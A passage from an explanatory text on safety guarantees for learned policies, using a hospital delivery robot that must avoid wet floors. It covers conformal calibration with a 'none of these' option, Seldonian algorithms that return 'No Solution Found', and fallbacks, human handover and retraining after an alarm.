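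To recalibrate, the hospital would have to relabel its cases under the new rule, with "none of these" as the right answer wherever every plan breaks it. It can reuse old cases if their records show which floors were wet. The cases must include wet mornings about as often as the robot will encounter them. The hospital would also have to tell the verifier about the new rule and make sure the descriptions mention wet floors.

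If it changed only the labels, calibration would still restore the 85%, but only by making the shortlist much longer. Suppose "none of these" is the right answer in 16 of the 80 cases and the verifier gives it a probability of 0.02 each time. Those 16 cases have scores of 0.98, so the 69th smallest score is also 0.98. The shortlist then includes every option with a probability of at least 0.02, and the robot asks a question before almost every trip. This is safer than driving through water, but the porters would probably switch the robot off because of the constant questions.

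A hospital that cares specifically about incapable cases should calibrate on those alone. It needs at least 6 such cases for an 85% target and at least 99 for a 99% target, because with fewer, no score is high enough to serve as the threshold.

### "No Solution Found"

A learning algorithm can also refuse to return a policy in the first place. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a framework for such algorithms, which they call *Seldonian* after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function $g$ that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, and a tolerated chance of error $\delta$. An algorithm $a$ that learns from data $D$ must satisfy

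$$P\big(g(a(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta$$

For the hospital, $g$ could be the rate of wet crossings minus 1%. A typical Seldonian algorithm uses one part of its data to find the most promising candidate and the other part to calculate an upper bound on that candidate's $g$. If the bound is above zero, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which always counts as acceptable. A pessimistic selector would return the option with the lowest upper bound even if that bound were 3.4%, whereas this test would reject it.

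The split also keeps a long list of candidates from creating more chances of a lucky pass, because only one candidate reaches the safety test. An operator can easily lose this protection by testing another candidate on the same data after each refusal.

UMass Amherst's overview of the method describes an experiment, published in 2019, that used data from 43,303 students to predict university grades from entrance exams. Three standard algorithms tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept this difference within a limit the user had set. Thomas and colleagues also applied the framework to insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the behaviour to avoid was an increase in dangerously low blood sugar. Because that limit is relative to the previous treatment, a new treatment can pass while leaving patients with as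 many dangerous episodes as before, which may still be too many.

The guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful, since one that always returned "No Solution Found" would satisfy it. The framework also can't prevent behaviour that the user never thought to define as unacceptable.

A refusal can mean that no candidate is adequate or that there is too little data to certify one. A 1% limit requires 299 clean trials, so with fewer the algorithm would refuse even a perfect policy.

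The operator can separate the two causes by also calculating a lower bound. If a policy's upper bound is below the limit, the operator can use that policy. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the policy needs more testing. If every policy's lower bound is above the limit, choosing any one of them won't meet the requirement, and further tests are unlikely to change that. The operator then has to find an adequate way to combine the policies or train a new one.

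### What should happen after an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response, and it works for a delivery robot in a wide, dry corridor but not for the plant that tips over by itself. With no control signal, that plant's output doubles every 0.7 seconds. The controller with $C=0.8$ can't stabilise the plant, but it lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 seconds, which gives someone five times as long to reach the emergency brake. When no option is adequate, the right response may therefore be to use the least bad one for a short time, provided the system also raises the alarm.

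A fallback needs its own check against the requirement. If an alarm correctly signals that no policy in the set is adequate, a fallback from the same set can't meet the whole requirement either, but it may meet part of it. A robot that returns to its dock stays off wet floors but doesn't deliver the medicine. A weaker model such as GPT-5.2 may be a good fallback for withholding offensive hacking help but a bad one for testing a client's defences. Operators should decide in advance which part of the requirement they are willing to give up.

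They also have to test the fallback on the cases that trigger it, which are often harder than average. Suppose the system accepts 95% of cases and breaks the rule in 0.5% of them. If the fallback breaks it in 20% of the rest, the overall violation rate is about 1.5%, above a 1% limit. The same fallback might break the rule in only 0.5% of ordinary cases and look safe in a general test.

Handing over to a person works if the person has enough time and can do something that the policies can't. A porter, for example, can carry the medicine up the ramp, but someone who can only choose between Direct, Cautious and Quiet has the same coverage gap as the selector. Frequent alarms also take up porters' time. A hospital that makes 200 deliveries a day and gets an alarm on 10% of them needs a porter for 20 extra trips a day.

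Of these responses, only new training adds behaviour to the set, and the alarms show where to collect examples. The hospital's examples would be trips on which a person steers the robot over the ramp. The porter should keep making the ramp trips until the new policy has passed a safety test on fresh deliveries, including some on wet mornings. The verifier also needs recalibrating, because its threshold was set for plans that never used the ramp.
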